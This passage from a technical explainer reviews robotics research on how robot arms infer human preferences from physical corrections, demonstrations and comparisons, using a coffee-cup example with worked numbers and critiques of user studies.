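But suppose the user's hand slips further, and the push changes closeness to the table by +0.25 and uprightness by −0.30. Uprightness has now changed most, so only its weight changes, from 0.80 to 0.50, and the table weight stays at 0.20. The user wanted to lower the cup, but the only weight that changed was one they meant to leave alone. All-at-once learning would also have lowered the uprightness weight to 0.50, but it would at least have raised the table weight to 0.45.

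The rule fails here because it compares only the sizes of the changes, so a large accidental tilt is treated as if the user wanted the cup tilted. Size also depends on how the designers scaled the features. Losey and colleagues normalised theirs to have the same sensitivity, but there is no natural way to decide how many degrees of tilt equal a centimetre of height. If the designers had chosen a scale on which the same tilt counted as −0.15, the rule would have picked the table weight. A user cannot tell this from the feel of the arm.

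A person who wants to change two features can change them one after the other, because the software chooses which feature to update at every timestep. Saying "lower, but keep it level" would name the features directly, but software would then have to translate the words into weights. Neither update rule helps if the person is pushing to correct something that no feature represents, because both will still change the weight of some listed feature.

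### What happened when people pushed

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation. Their simulated person wanted the coffee cup closer to the table and had no preference about its distance from their own body, and the robot started with both weights at zero. When the person corrected the robot perfectly, the two rules gave identical results. The researchers then added random errors and a bias that made the person tend to pull the cup towards their body while pushing it down. Over 100 runs, this person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. Much of the extra correction undid what the robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person. The one-at-a-time rule suits this set-up very well, since only one weight needed to change and the error was a side effect of changing it.

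The first study with people, from 2017, compared a learning robot with an impedance-controlled one that did not learn. Its ten participants did each of the three tasks (tilt, height and laptop) twice with each robot. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got motions closer to the ones they had been shown. On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, and its collaboration at 4.8, compared with 1.8. They didn't find it more predictable (4.7, compared with 4.9). One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode", which is consistent with the planner switching to a different best path.

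The statistical tests of force and time seem to treat the 120 attempts as independent, although only ten people made them, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. But the differences in the ratings, which the researchers tested person by person, were just as clear.

This study could hardly have detected unintended learning. In each task the robot could change only the wrong weight, so a push could not change any other. Bajcsy and colleagues also measured performance only on that weight's feature. If someone tilted the cup while pushing it away from the laptop, the tilt didn't lower either robot's score.

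In the second study, twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, compared the two rules on a robot with adjustable weights for cup angle and height above the table. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other both weights were. Before each task, the researchers told participants which features the robot knew about and which rule it was using, which an ordinary user at home would not know.

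| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Match between final and intended weights | No significant difference | Better with one-at-a-time |
| Cup angle on the path the robot had learned | Better with one-at-a-time | Better with one-at-a-time |
| Height on the path the robot had learned | Better with all-at-once | Better with one-at-a-time |
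| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The one-at-a-time rule makes fewer wrong updates partly because it changes only one weight per timestep, while the all-at-once rule can change both. The final weights are better evidence, and the one-at-a-time rule clearly improved them when people had two things to fix. Under the all-at-once rule, the match between learned and intended weights got worse partway through that task before recovering. Losey and colleagues take this as a sign that people taught the robot something wrong and then had to undo it.

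The worse result for height in the one-weight task is harder to explain, and the researchers call it surprising. One possible cause is the second kind of push described above. Whenever a participant's push changed the cup's angle more than its height, the rule did not change the table weight, even though it was the only weight that needed to change.

Participants agreed less often that they had needed to undo corrections with the robot that updated one weight at a time, and they thought it was better at learning what they meant. But they pushed about as hard and as long with both robots, so the reduction in effort seen in simulation didn't appear. The arm's motions were also about equally good overall, perhaps because participants had their hands on the arm during the task. A person can hold a cup level even if the robot's weight on cup angle is wrong, and the wrong weight causes problems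 after the person lets go.

Both studies used two or three features that were easy to understand. Bajcsy and colleagues warned in 2017 that real objectives will have more, and that a push may carry information about only some of them. With ten features, a clumsy push could change nine weights by mistake under the all-at-once rule. Under the other rule, the intended feature would have to change more than any of the other nine for the robot to update the right weight. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that robots would need to actively gather information to find out what a person was trying to correct.

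### Pushes that belong together

Both rules keep a single best guess for each weight. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argued that a robot should also track how unsure it is about the person's preferences. The derivation above gives a rough idea of why this might help. If each weight had its own α, a robot that was confident about uprightness could use 0.1 for that weight and keep 1 for the table weight. Five of the original downward pushes would then lower the uprightness weight from 0.80 to 0.74 instead of 0.20. But if the robot is confident and wrong, the user needs ten times as many corrections to change its estimate by the same amount.

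The derivation also assumes that each push reflects the person's objective independently of the pushes before and after it. But people often correct a robot in stages. Someone may push the cup down, see that it has tilted, and then level it. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied a case where people have to do this. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can move only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the correct side has to squeeze or stretch the bag, and a push on the other arm then restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push in isolation infers that the shape of the bag doesn't matter.

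Li and colleagues score the whole series of pushes instead. For a candidate list of weights θ and a series of K pushes, the score is

D(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵏ θ·Φ(ξₖ) − γ Σ‖aₖ‖²

where ξₖ is the path after push number k and aₖ is the force of that push. The first sum gives credit for every intermediate path as well as the last one, with a factor δ that can make earlier paths count for less. The second sum subtracts the effort. The software then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any series of K pushes could have reached under the same weights, and takes the probability of the person's pushes to be roughly exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)).

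Comparing the person's pushes with the best possible series keeps the robot from wrongly concluding that the bag's shape doesn't matter. Suppose the software considers two candidates, one in which shape matters and one in which it doesn't, and take some invented scores. If shape matters, even the best series has to squeeze the bag for a moment, so D* is only 3.0, and the person's pushes score 2.8. If shape doesn't matter, the second push was wasted effort, so the best series scores 4.0 and the person's only 3.0. These scores give exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so a robot that started at even odds now assigns a 69% probability to the candidate in which shape matters. Finding D* is slow because the software has to search over both the timing and the force of the pushes, but it can do this before the task begins.

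Nine people each attempted the two-arm task five times in person. The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates, so guessing would succeed about 33% of the time.

| How the robot used the pushes | Correct weights |
|---|---|
| As one series | 82% |
| Each push on its own | 31% |
| Only the final path, after all the pushes | 53% |

The robot that considered each push on its own did no better than guessing. Its estimates often began well and got worse as more corrections came in. Learning from only the final path wasn't enough either, because people never managed to get both the position and the shape of the bag right along the whole route. In an online version, 15 people used arrow keys to steer simulated robots. With two robots, learning from the whole series of corrections again worked best. With a single robot, the final path worked about as well as the series, because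 people could correct the motion almost completely.

The coffee arm is closer to the single robot than to the two-arm task. A user with two hands can sometimes lower a cup and keep it level in one movement, and a user who can't may still end up with a path that is nearly right. Li and colleagues designed the two-arm task so that no single push could be right, which makes it an especially hard test for the independence assumption. Choosing among three lists of weights is also easier than estimating the weights as numbers. The method also depends on users making every correction that is needed. If a user lowers the cup and never notices the tilt, the method has no second correction to use in interpreting the first.

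### Other evidence about what the person meant

A demonstration, or a choice between two motions, could make up for a clumsy push. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) combines all three. It replaces the weighted sum with three small neural networks, which learn to score whatever the person provides above its alternatives. For a correction, the alternatives are the robot's original motion and a set of random variations on the correction itself. The robot can also show the person two motions that the networks disagree about and ask which is better. For the coffee arm, a choice between a low, level path and a low, tilted one would be strong evidence of which tilt the person prefers.

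The random variations could still cause a problem when part of a correction is accidental. If a person lowers the cup and tips it by accident, some of the variations will keep the cup slightly more level than the correction did. The network learns to score those variations below the correction, so the method treats the tilt as intended unless the other inputs outweigh it.

Mehta and Losey's simulated users couldn't reveal this problem, because they gave corrections that were optimal for the task. In those tests, a real robot arm learned to keep a cup near a table, away from a laptop, or upright, from one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had all the relevant features, the networks did no better than two older methods based on weighted sums. They matched both on the table task, had higher regret than one on the laptop task, and had higher regret than both on the cup task. The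 networks did better when features were missing. These results give little reason to abandon the weighted sum for a robot that has the right features and needs the right weights.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses a source of evidence that the earlier methods mostly ignored, the moment at which a person decides to step in. The data came from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects, and they supplied 876 corrections. Wang turned each correction into pairs of situations, one better than the other, and trained a model to give the better one a higher value. There were two kinds of pairs:

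- Pairs from after the intervention say how the person corrected the robot. The corrected motion should have a higher value than the motion it replaced, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points.
- Pairs from before the intervention say when the person lost patience. In one version, the value falls at every step until the person steps in. In another, it rises to a peak and then falls.

Treating a correction as a comparison is more cautious than the all-at-once rule. The first downward push on the coffee arm changed the table feature by +0.30 and the uprightness feature by −0.12. If the person prefers the corrected path, 0.30 times the table weight must exceed 0.12 times the uprightness weight, so the table weight must be more than 0.4 times the uprightness weight. Raising the table weight from 0.20 to just over 0.32 is enough, and uprightness can stay at 0.80. Four more pushes of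 the same kind would add very little. But lowering the uprightness weight to just under 0.50 would also satisfy the comparison, so one comparison doesn't show which weight was wrong.

Timing could help to show whether the person pushed because of the cup's height or its tilt. Just before the push, the cup was level and too high. If the person had grown steadily less happy with the motion up to that point, the tilt can't have been the reason, because the cup hadn't tilted yet. Wang didn't test this use of timing. The features in the study describe how directly, smoothly and predictably the arm moves towards a goal, not the angle of a cup or its distance from a laptop.

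Wang tested the learned values in two other ways. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, from a grid of possible positions one centimetre apart. The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the target exactly. In the runs used to choose the models, the point-by-point comparisons from after the intervention had the lowest error, 0.07. The same comparisons had an error of 1.57 with a weighted sum in place of a neural network. The second was to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The steadily falling values did best, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the point-by-point comparisons.

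A model that combined the two kinds of evidence did well on both tests, but not significantly better than the best model using only one kind. It did about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen. When Wang shuffled the order of the values leading up to an intervention, the combined model got significantly worse at predicting when people would step in, which shows that the order carries information about timing.

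These tests don't yet show that a robot can learn safely from pushes. The models received the correct goal both during training and when predicting the time of an intervention. Every motion in the data ended in a correction, so the error of 0.94 seconds doesn't measure how often a robot would predict a push that never came. Wang hasn't yet used the learned values to control a robot, and leaves it to future work to test whether this would reduce repeat corrections. The twelve-person study therefore remains the most direct evidence here on unintended learning from pushes.

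## What happens when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about?

Suppose the coffee arm has only one feature, closeness to the table, and it carries the cup at the right height but tilted. The user takes hold of the arm and turns the cup level. The robot's objective has no feature for tilt, so the software can't record what the user wanted. But the arm also sinks a little as the cup turns, and the software measures that. If closeness to the table rises by 0.15, the ordinary push update (with α = 1, as before) raises the table weight from 0.20 to 0.35, and the arm now carries the cup too low as well as tilted.

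*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case in which a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to move lower. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), pushes meant to level the tilted cup kept changing the weight on the table feature, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

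Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights, as Losey and O'Malley proposed, doesn't solve the problem of a missing feature. The software still works out which list of weights is most likely to be right, and doesn't allow for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

### Estimating β for each push

The remedy in both papers is to estimate the rationality coefficient, β, for each push instead of treating it as a constant. This assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, so someone who twists the arm hard and lowers the cup only slightly was probably trying to do something else.

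The software therefore takes the feature count that the push produced and searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same count. It then compares the two:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the user's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, and k is the number of values that describe a push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. The constant λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Bobu and colleagues left it out in 2018. Some invented pushes, with λ = 1, show how the estimate behaves.

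| Push | Effort used, ‖u‖² | Least effort needed, ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down, to lower the cup | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Twist, to level the cup | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same twist with a quarter of the force | 0.25 | 0.006 | 14.3 |

The first two rows come out as intended, but the third shows a weakness in the formula. The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so a gentle twist can get a higher β̂ than a firm push straight down. But a gentle twist also changes the features less, which limits the harm.

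A value of β̂ means little by itself. The researchers therefore collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and recorded which values occurred when the robot had the relevant feature and which occurred when it didn't. From these records, and starting from even odds, the software calculates p, the probability that a feature in the robot's list explains the push. It does this separately for each feature, because people often change more than one by accident. The update then becomes

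new θ = old θ + αc(Φ(ξᴴ) − Φ(ξᴿ)), with c = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀)

This is the ordinary rule with an extra factor, c, between 0 and 1. L₁ is how likely the observed feature changes are if the person was acting on the weights θ. L₀ is how likely they are if they were accidental, under the model's assumption that accidental changes scatter around zero. L₁ depends on the new weights, so the software has to solve the equation numerically. When p is 1, c is 1 and the robot learns as before. When p is 0, the weights don't change.

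Suppose that values of β̂ near 0.9 are nine times as common when the relevant feature is missing as when it is present. Then p is 0.1 after the twist, and if L₁ and L₀ are equal, c is 0.1 too. The accidental sinking now raises the table weight only from 0.20 to 0.215, so it would take about ten such twists to raise it as much as one did before.

### Tests with pushes

Bobu and colleagues collected the labelled pushes by having 12 people push a robot arm holding a cup. They asked each person to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during this study. Afterwards, the researchers ran the estimate on the recordings with different feature lists, so the same push could count as explained with one list and unexplained with another. β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature the person was correcting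 (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes had β̂ values close to zero, but they still changed the counts of the listed features, and an arm using the ordinary rule would have learned from those changes.

Another 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a learning robot in person. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both the ordinary rule and the adapted one, without being told how either worked. Where the feature was missing, the researchers also asked participants to correct any unwanted changes that followed.

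When the robot lacked the feature, the adapted rule brought the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and the weights moved around less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have interfered with ordinary corrections. Bobu and colleagues call the first measure regret, but they calculate it from differences in feature counts, not from scores. Their tests also seem to treat the 192 recorded runs as nearly independent, although they came from only 12 people.

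Participants reported less unintended learning with the adapted rule. (The printed p-value is 0.0046, but the test statistic and degrees of freedom beside it give about 0.02.) They didn't think it made the robot better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot without an uprightness feature can't learn to keep the cup level under either rule. The adapted rule only stops it from learning to carry the cup lower.

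### Clumsy people and coincidences

A low β̂ doesn't show that a feature is missing, because a user who wants the cup lower but pushes the arm sideways also wastes effort. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

In one example from their study of demonstrations, 12 people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup past a laptop, from a shelf to just above a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked for a path close to the table, most people lowered the cup gradually, but the best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once and stays just above it. The robot's features therefore seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly, even though they included the right one. The software needed all 12 demonstrations together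 to identify the table weight with reasonable confidence.

The software also made the opposite mistake. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the software usually, and correctly, found no convincing explanation. But from one starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the software inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Adding features makes such coincidences more likely, because there are more ways to explain any one movement. Bobu and colleagues think the robot then needs many varied examples, since a wrong explanation that fits one may not fit them all.

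The method also needs the labelled pushes. One of its settings controls how widely accidental changes scatter. If that setting is far too high or far too low, L₀ goes to 0, c goes to 1, and the robot learns from every push again.

### Teaching a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, propose that the robot should ask the user for feature traces once its software has found that no feature explains a push. A feature trace is a movement that starts where the missing feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach distance from the laptop, the user places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. To teach uprightness, the user could start with the cup level and slowly tip it.

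A small neural network then learns the feature, φ, as a number between 0 and 1. It learns from pairs of arm positions, s and s′, using a formula much like the one for noisily rational choices:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Within a trace, every earlier position should have a higher value than every later one. Across traces, the starting points should have roughly equal values, and so should the end points. A few traces therefore supply a lot of data. A trace with 39 positions gives 741 pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 from comparing the starts with each other and the ends with each other. The formula also allows for an unsteady hand, since even a position with the value 1 has only a 73% chance of ranking above one with the value 0.

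The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then updates the weights again using the push that its existing features couldn't account for. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which should now be the new one. In the coffee example, the twist that had raised the weight on the table feature would now raise the weight on uprightness.

Bobu and colleagues first taught a real arm six features themselves, including keeping a coffee cup upright. With enough traces, the networks came close to most of the intended features. The least accurate network was for a feature that kept the arm away from two objects and, to a lesser extent, from the space between them. The researchers then compared their method with one that trains a neural network to learn the whole objective from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features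 and lacked a third. Feature traces produced objectives closer to the intended one at every amount of data, although demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 positions compared with 39 for a trace.

The networks had trouble learning from the arm's positions and the hand's orientation together, because they picked up accidental correlations between the two. The researchers therefore trained each network on only one of these, which they could do because they knew what they were teaching. A robot in a kitchen would first have to find out whether the missing feature concerned where the cup was or how it was tilted.

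Because of the pandemic, the 12 people in the user study used a cursor to drag a simulated arm. They came from the campus community, and all had technical backgrounds. Each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and a personal-space feature that matters more in front of a person than at the side. The errors in their features were much closer to the errors in the researchers' features than to those of untrained networks. The difference between users and researchers wasn't significant (p = 0.096), but Bobu and colleagues don't conclude that the two were equally good. The users' features, combined with pushes from an expert, also produced better objectives than expert demonstrations did.

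These participants knew which feature to teach because the researchers had described it and shown it to them. Someone who has just grabbed a robot's arm may know only that the motion felt wrong. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as something a person might care about but not know how to teach. The user study didn't include uprightness, so the evidence that traces work for it comes from the researchers' own teaching.

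*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses traces before any push has gone wrong. The person teaches each feature separately, then gives demonstrations from which the robot learns how to combine the features. This should make the demonstrations easier to interpret, because they only have to show how much each feature matters.

### A feature that stopped working when the laptop moved

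Asking for a new feature is the wrong response if the robot already has the right one but learned it badly. Suppose the user taught the robot to avoid a laptop that stood in the middle of the table. The network received the positions of the arm and every object, but it may have learned to avoid the middle of the table instead. When someone moves the laptop, the arm passes over it, the user pushes the arm away, and no feature explains the push. If the robot learns a new feature each time this happens, it accumulates near-copies of the same feature, which make it more likely that some feature will explain a later push by coincidence.

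Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check. The software shifts both the planned path and the corrected path by the distance the laptop has moved, as if the laptop were still in its old place, and then estimates β again for each feature. If a feature explains the shifted push well, it belongs to the laptop, and the robot moves the feature to the laptop's new position. If no feature does, the robot asks the person to teach a new one.

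In their example, the robot had learned one feature for a laptop and another for a vase, each with high values near its object. Near the laptop's new position, both features had counts of zero on both the planned and corrected paths, so neither explained the push. After the shift, the laptop feature's count was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected path, while the vase feature's count stayed at zero. The push made sense as an attempt to avoid the laptop, so the robot moved the laptop feature.

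This was a simulation with two objects, and the paper doesn't report a user study. The check assumes that each push concerns a single feature, but the earlier experiments on accidental tilting give some reason to doubt this. Someone also has to decide how high the new β must be before the robot moves a feature. If the threshold is too low, a clumsy push beside the laptop could make the robot move a feature that was already right.

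### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a careful feature trace changes several things at once. An arm that moves away from the laptop may also move away from the table's edge and from a cup beside the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the user move the objects instead of correcting the arm's motion. The robot replays the same motion while the user drags the laptop out of its way, until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the laptop's position can explain why it became acceptable. The robot is virtual and shown in extended reality, so starting with the arm in a bad place can't break anything.

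The researchers compared the earlier feature-trace network with two kinds of model. A relational model receives precomputed measurements of the robot hand's relation to each object, such as distance, and the object's type and properties, such as "open", "fragile" or "hot". A graph model has to infer these relations, but it can also represent relations between objects, such as an open cup next to a laptop.

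In the most informative test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. When the researchers taught the feature by moving the robot's arm, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, the relational model learned a feature close to the intended one. The graph models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the earlier network couldn't connect the feature with the laptop.

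Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, and they have yet to test whether other people would know when to move the robot and when to move the objects. They also leave the weight of the new feature to future work, which would use the point at which a motion just becomes acceptable to judge how much the person would give up for more distance. The user still has to move the arm to teach a robot to keep its cup upright, because the tilt is part of the motion, and moving the laptop leaves the motion unchanged.

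In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while it carried an open cup. The researchers gave ordinary robot traces with an open cup and an equal number, marked "no preference", with a closed cup. The earlier network had no information about the cup, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models learned almost perfectly that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed.

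### Features that matter only in some situations

A fixed weight on distance from the laptop can't account for whether the cup is open or full. If the weight is low, the robot carries a full cup over the laptop, and if it is high, the robot makes a needless detour with an empty one. If the robot learns a single weight from pushes in both situations, it may settle on an intermediate value that suits neither.

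In Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, the weights stay the same and the features change with the situation. For each feature, a neural network learns a calibrated feature, φ′, which depends on the original value and on everything else the robot knows about the scene. The score of a situation s is then

R(s) = θ·φ′(s)

Suppose the original feature gives the cup's distance from the laptop a value of 0.2 when the cup is close and 0.9 when it is far away. The calibrated feature might keep those values for a full cup but give 0.95 and 1 for an empty one. If the laptop weight is 1, moving away adds 0.7 to the score when the cup is full and only 0.05 when it is empty. The score therefore strongly favours going around the laptop only when the cup has coffee in it. The weight still represents how much the user cares about protecting the laptop compared with other aims.

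To learn these features, the robot has to separate how much a feature matters in a given situation, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call its saliency, from how the person trades it off against other features. An ordinary comparison doesn't separate the two. If a user prefers an empty cup held at an angle near the laptop to a full cup held level near it, the reason could be that an empty cup poses no danger to the laptop, or that tilt has a low weight.

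Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead ask the user which of two situations better respects a single feature. If the feature is distance from the laptop, the user picks the empty cup, whatever they think about tilt. The user can also say that the two situations are equal. For example, two positions near a switched-off stove respect the stove-distance feature equally well, and saying so teaches the robot to ignore that distance when the stove is off. Once the robot has learned the features, it learns their weights from ordinary comparisons.

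The researchers tested this with simulated users in three settings, where an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared their method with networks that learned the effects of context indirectly, from general preferences. It needed a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, not counting the 100 or 300 questions each method used to learn its features. With only five to ten preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. That advantage was largest when context affected only one feature and the researchers had specified that feature for their method. The simulated users' objectives were also weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes.

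Some of the learned features were wrong in ways that matter for the coffee arm. The networks sometimes failed to learn when a feature didn't matter at all, such as when the cup was empty. With a full cup, the laptop feature had low values almost everywhere, including places where the cup was far enough from the laptop. A robot using that feature would gain little by moving the cup away. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame the random choice of questions, which can leave important situations uncovered.

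Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then tried the questions in person, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. After 50 practice questions, they answered 100 about how far a utensil should stay from a person and 100 about how far it should stay from a stove. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original, and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers. They rated all the trained versions significantly higher than the original. Training on 50 answers gave significantly better results than 25, with little further improvement at 100. Participants judged pictures of the features but didn't set weights or watch a robot use them, so the study shows that people can answer the questions, but not that the robot would then behave as they wanted.

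Their answers also differed. For distance from a person, six of the 12 shared a broadly similar preference, and the other six had five variations among them. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. Building in the most common version of either feature would therefore have suited only about half of these people.

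## Why can demonstrations and comparisons give a feature the wrong weight?

A robot can have every feature it needs, watch many sincere demonstrations, and still learn a weight for the laptop feature that is ten times too low. This can happen because people don't attend equally to everything they care about. Merker and colleagues' formula gives each feature its own β, and under that formula the robot can learn only the product of β and the weight from demonstrations.

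Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both give uprightness a weight of 1 and closeness to the table a weight of 0.5. Both attend fully to these features (β = 1 for each). Ana also wants the cup well away from the laptop, but she is too busy keeping the cup level to think about that. Ben hardly cares about the laptop, and his demonstrations reflect this accurately.

| | Attention to laptop (β₂) | Laptop weight (θ₂) | Product | Chance of demonstrating the path around | Best path by own weights |
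|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 12% | Around the laptop |
| Ben | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12% | Over the laptop |

With the feature totals from the first example, the exponent in the formula is 9 + 0.2 + 4 = 13.2 for the path over the laptop and 8 + 0.7 + 2.5 = 11.2 for the path around it. These numbers are the same for both users, so their demonstrations have the same probabilities. More demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of the product, but they wouldn't distinguish Ana from Ben. A robot that assumes full attention learns a laptop weight of 0.1 for both. This is right for Ben, but by Ana's weights the robot's path has a regret of 2.5.

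Ana's neglect of the laptop changes the ratio between her weights. Estimating one β for the whole motion wouldn't correct this, because it scales every weight equally and leaves the best path unchanged.

### Asking about the features that vary

In Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the robot looks for features that the user may have neglected and asks about them. The method relies on people's tendency to produce similar values of a feature across demonstrations when they are controlling it. Suppose five demonstrations have laptop-distance totals of 2, 7, 4, 9 and 3, and uprightness totals of 8, 9, 8, 9 and 8. The variance is 8.5 for laptop distance and 0.3 for uprightness, so the user seems to have controlled the cup's angle but not its distance from the laptop.

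Features have different scales, so the software needs a separate reference for what counts as a large variance in each one. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of attended and neglected features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrators attended to it and when they didn't. The software uses these reference distributions to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the real demonstrations. Four features give 16 possible sets, and each further feature doubles the number.

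Ben's laptop distances vary exactly as much as Ana's, so a high variance doesn't show that the user cares about the feature. The robot therefore says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that distance. The software then fits one list of weights to all the demonstrations, but with different values of β. For the old demonstrations, β is low for the laptop and high for the other features, and for the new ones it is the reverse.

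If the high value is 1 and the low value is 0.1, the model predicts that in the new demonstrations Ana will go around the laptop 99% of the time and Ben 56%. If the robot starts with even odds between their two laptop weights, three trips around the laptop raise the probability of Ana's weight to 85%, while a single trip over it raises the probability of Ben's to 98%. This works only if the user attends to the laptop after the robot mentions it.

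The method could also fail to detect some features that the user neglected. If the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, the distance to it would vary little whatever the user wanted, and the software could wrongly classify that distance as carefully controlled. Simulating the demonstrators with the laptop in the same corner would reduce this risk, because the simulation would show that the distance varies little even when a demonstrator ignores the laptop.

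### Tests of the question

Simulated users gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. When they had neglected only the cup's angle, the laptop or the person, the method recovered good behaviour faster than asking about random features, and it performed almost as well as a version that was told which feature the user had neglected. There was less room for improvement when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. The simulated users followed the same formula the software assumed, so these tests don't show whether people neglect features in this way.

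Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Participants rated their experience operating robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so they weren't complete beginners. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions, and the software combined these with a fixed set of earlier ones.

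| What the robot did before the extra demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Only asked for them | −0.018 |
| Moved the mug in the way it thought best | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Normalised reward is the score that the learned objective's chosen paths get under the intended weights, as a share of the range of scores across all test paths. Naming the feature therefore improved the result by about 2% of that range, while the other extra demonstrations made it slightly worse. The difference between naming the feature and either alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

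The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. The study therefore didn't test whether the software can find a neglected feature in people's demonstrations. It also didn't test whether the robot can recognise when someone really doesn't care about a feature, since the researchers had told everyone that all four mattered.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from how the software weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted old and new demonstrations equally, the change after a named feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only naming the feature justifies this weighting, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. This is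 a good reason to name the feature, but the results give little evidence that naming it made the demonstrations themselves more useful.

After the robot named a feature, participants changed how they moved the mug, and most said that they had emphasised that feature. Those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But participants who were told the feature interpreted the request in two opposite ways. Some showed a safe working distance from the laptop and so moved closer to it than before, while others kept the mug as far away as possible. The average distance hardly changed (0.380, compared with 0.378 for unguided demonstrations), but the standard deviation across participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Naming a feature doesn't tell people whether to demonstrate the direction of their preference, its strength or an acceptable minimum.

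Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the workload. Five participants liked it best, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred watching said it gave them a specific motion to correct.

### Comparisons and coincidences

Comparing two motions is easier for the user than demonstrating one. Ana only has to say which motion she likes better, instead of steering an arm while thinking about four things at once. But a single choice doesn't show which feature she based it on.

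Suppose that in every pair of video clips, the arm that goes around the laptop also moves more slowly. The preferred motion has 5 more points of laptop distance and 5 more points of slowness, and the other features are equal. The noisily rational model then gives the probability of Ana's choice as

P(preferred motion) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(θ_laptop + θ_slow)))

Her choices can determine only the sum of the two weights, so a laptop weight of 1 and a slowness weight of 0 fit them exactly as well as the reverse. But the planner can evaluate motions that no clip showed.

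| Laptop weight, slowness weight | Slowly over the laptop (distance 2, slowness 10) | Quickly around it (distance 7, slowness 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
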